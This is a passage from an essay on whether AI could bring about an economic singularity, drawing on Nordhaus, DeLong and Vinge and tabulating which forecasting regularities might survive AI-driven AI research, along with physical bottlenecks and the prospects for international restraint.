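In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus asks a similar question about the whole economy. He argues that a singularity depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials. If it can't replace them, their slower growth limits the economy's growth, however quickly the supply of information increases. A bakery with unlimited recipes still needs flour and ovens. His tests suggested that the singularity was not near, but he ran them before ChatGPT,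 when computers could replace far less human work.

### What would change and what might not

Claims that "this time is different" have often been wrong, but some have been right. Investors believed it about internet companies shortly before the crash of 2000, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2001. But a landowner in 1700 who expected the next three centuries to resemble the previous three would not have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that the real singularity was the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see such deep change so fast. If he is right, one such break has already happened, and historians can study which regularities survived it.

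A claim that AI will break with the past therefore needs a mechanism and evidence that the mechanism is working. AI-driven research is a plausible mechanism, and METR's finding is some evidence for its early stages. But even if it works fully, it would not affect every kind of forecast equally:

| What a forecaster relies on | Would it still hold if AI did AI research? |
|---|---|
| Doubling times for time horizons and benchmark scores | Probably not, because people set the old pace |
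| The years firms take to reorganise around a new technology | Partly, because AI could plan the changes but people must still approve them |
| The time it takes to build power stations and chip factories | Mostly, until machines also do the building |
| The physical limits on computation | Yes |
| Rivalry between companies and between governments | Probably, as long as people run them |

Faster thinking does not speed up every part of research. If doctors need to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, they have to follow patients for five years, even if an AI designed the drug in an afternoon. Better theories or simulations could make some trials unnecessary, but people would first have to check them against real results, which take time to collect. AI research has fewer such delays than medicine, so it could speed up long before other sciences do.

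Vinge assumed that competition would defeat any attempt to stop AI, because a country that banned it would only ensure that another developed it first. This is a claim about how companies and governments behave, and the historical record is mixed. Governments have often failed to restrain arms races, but they agreed to restrict the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Those gases had affordable substitutes and gave no country a military advantage. AI differs in both respects, so the ozone agreement is weak evidence that governments could agree to slow AI.
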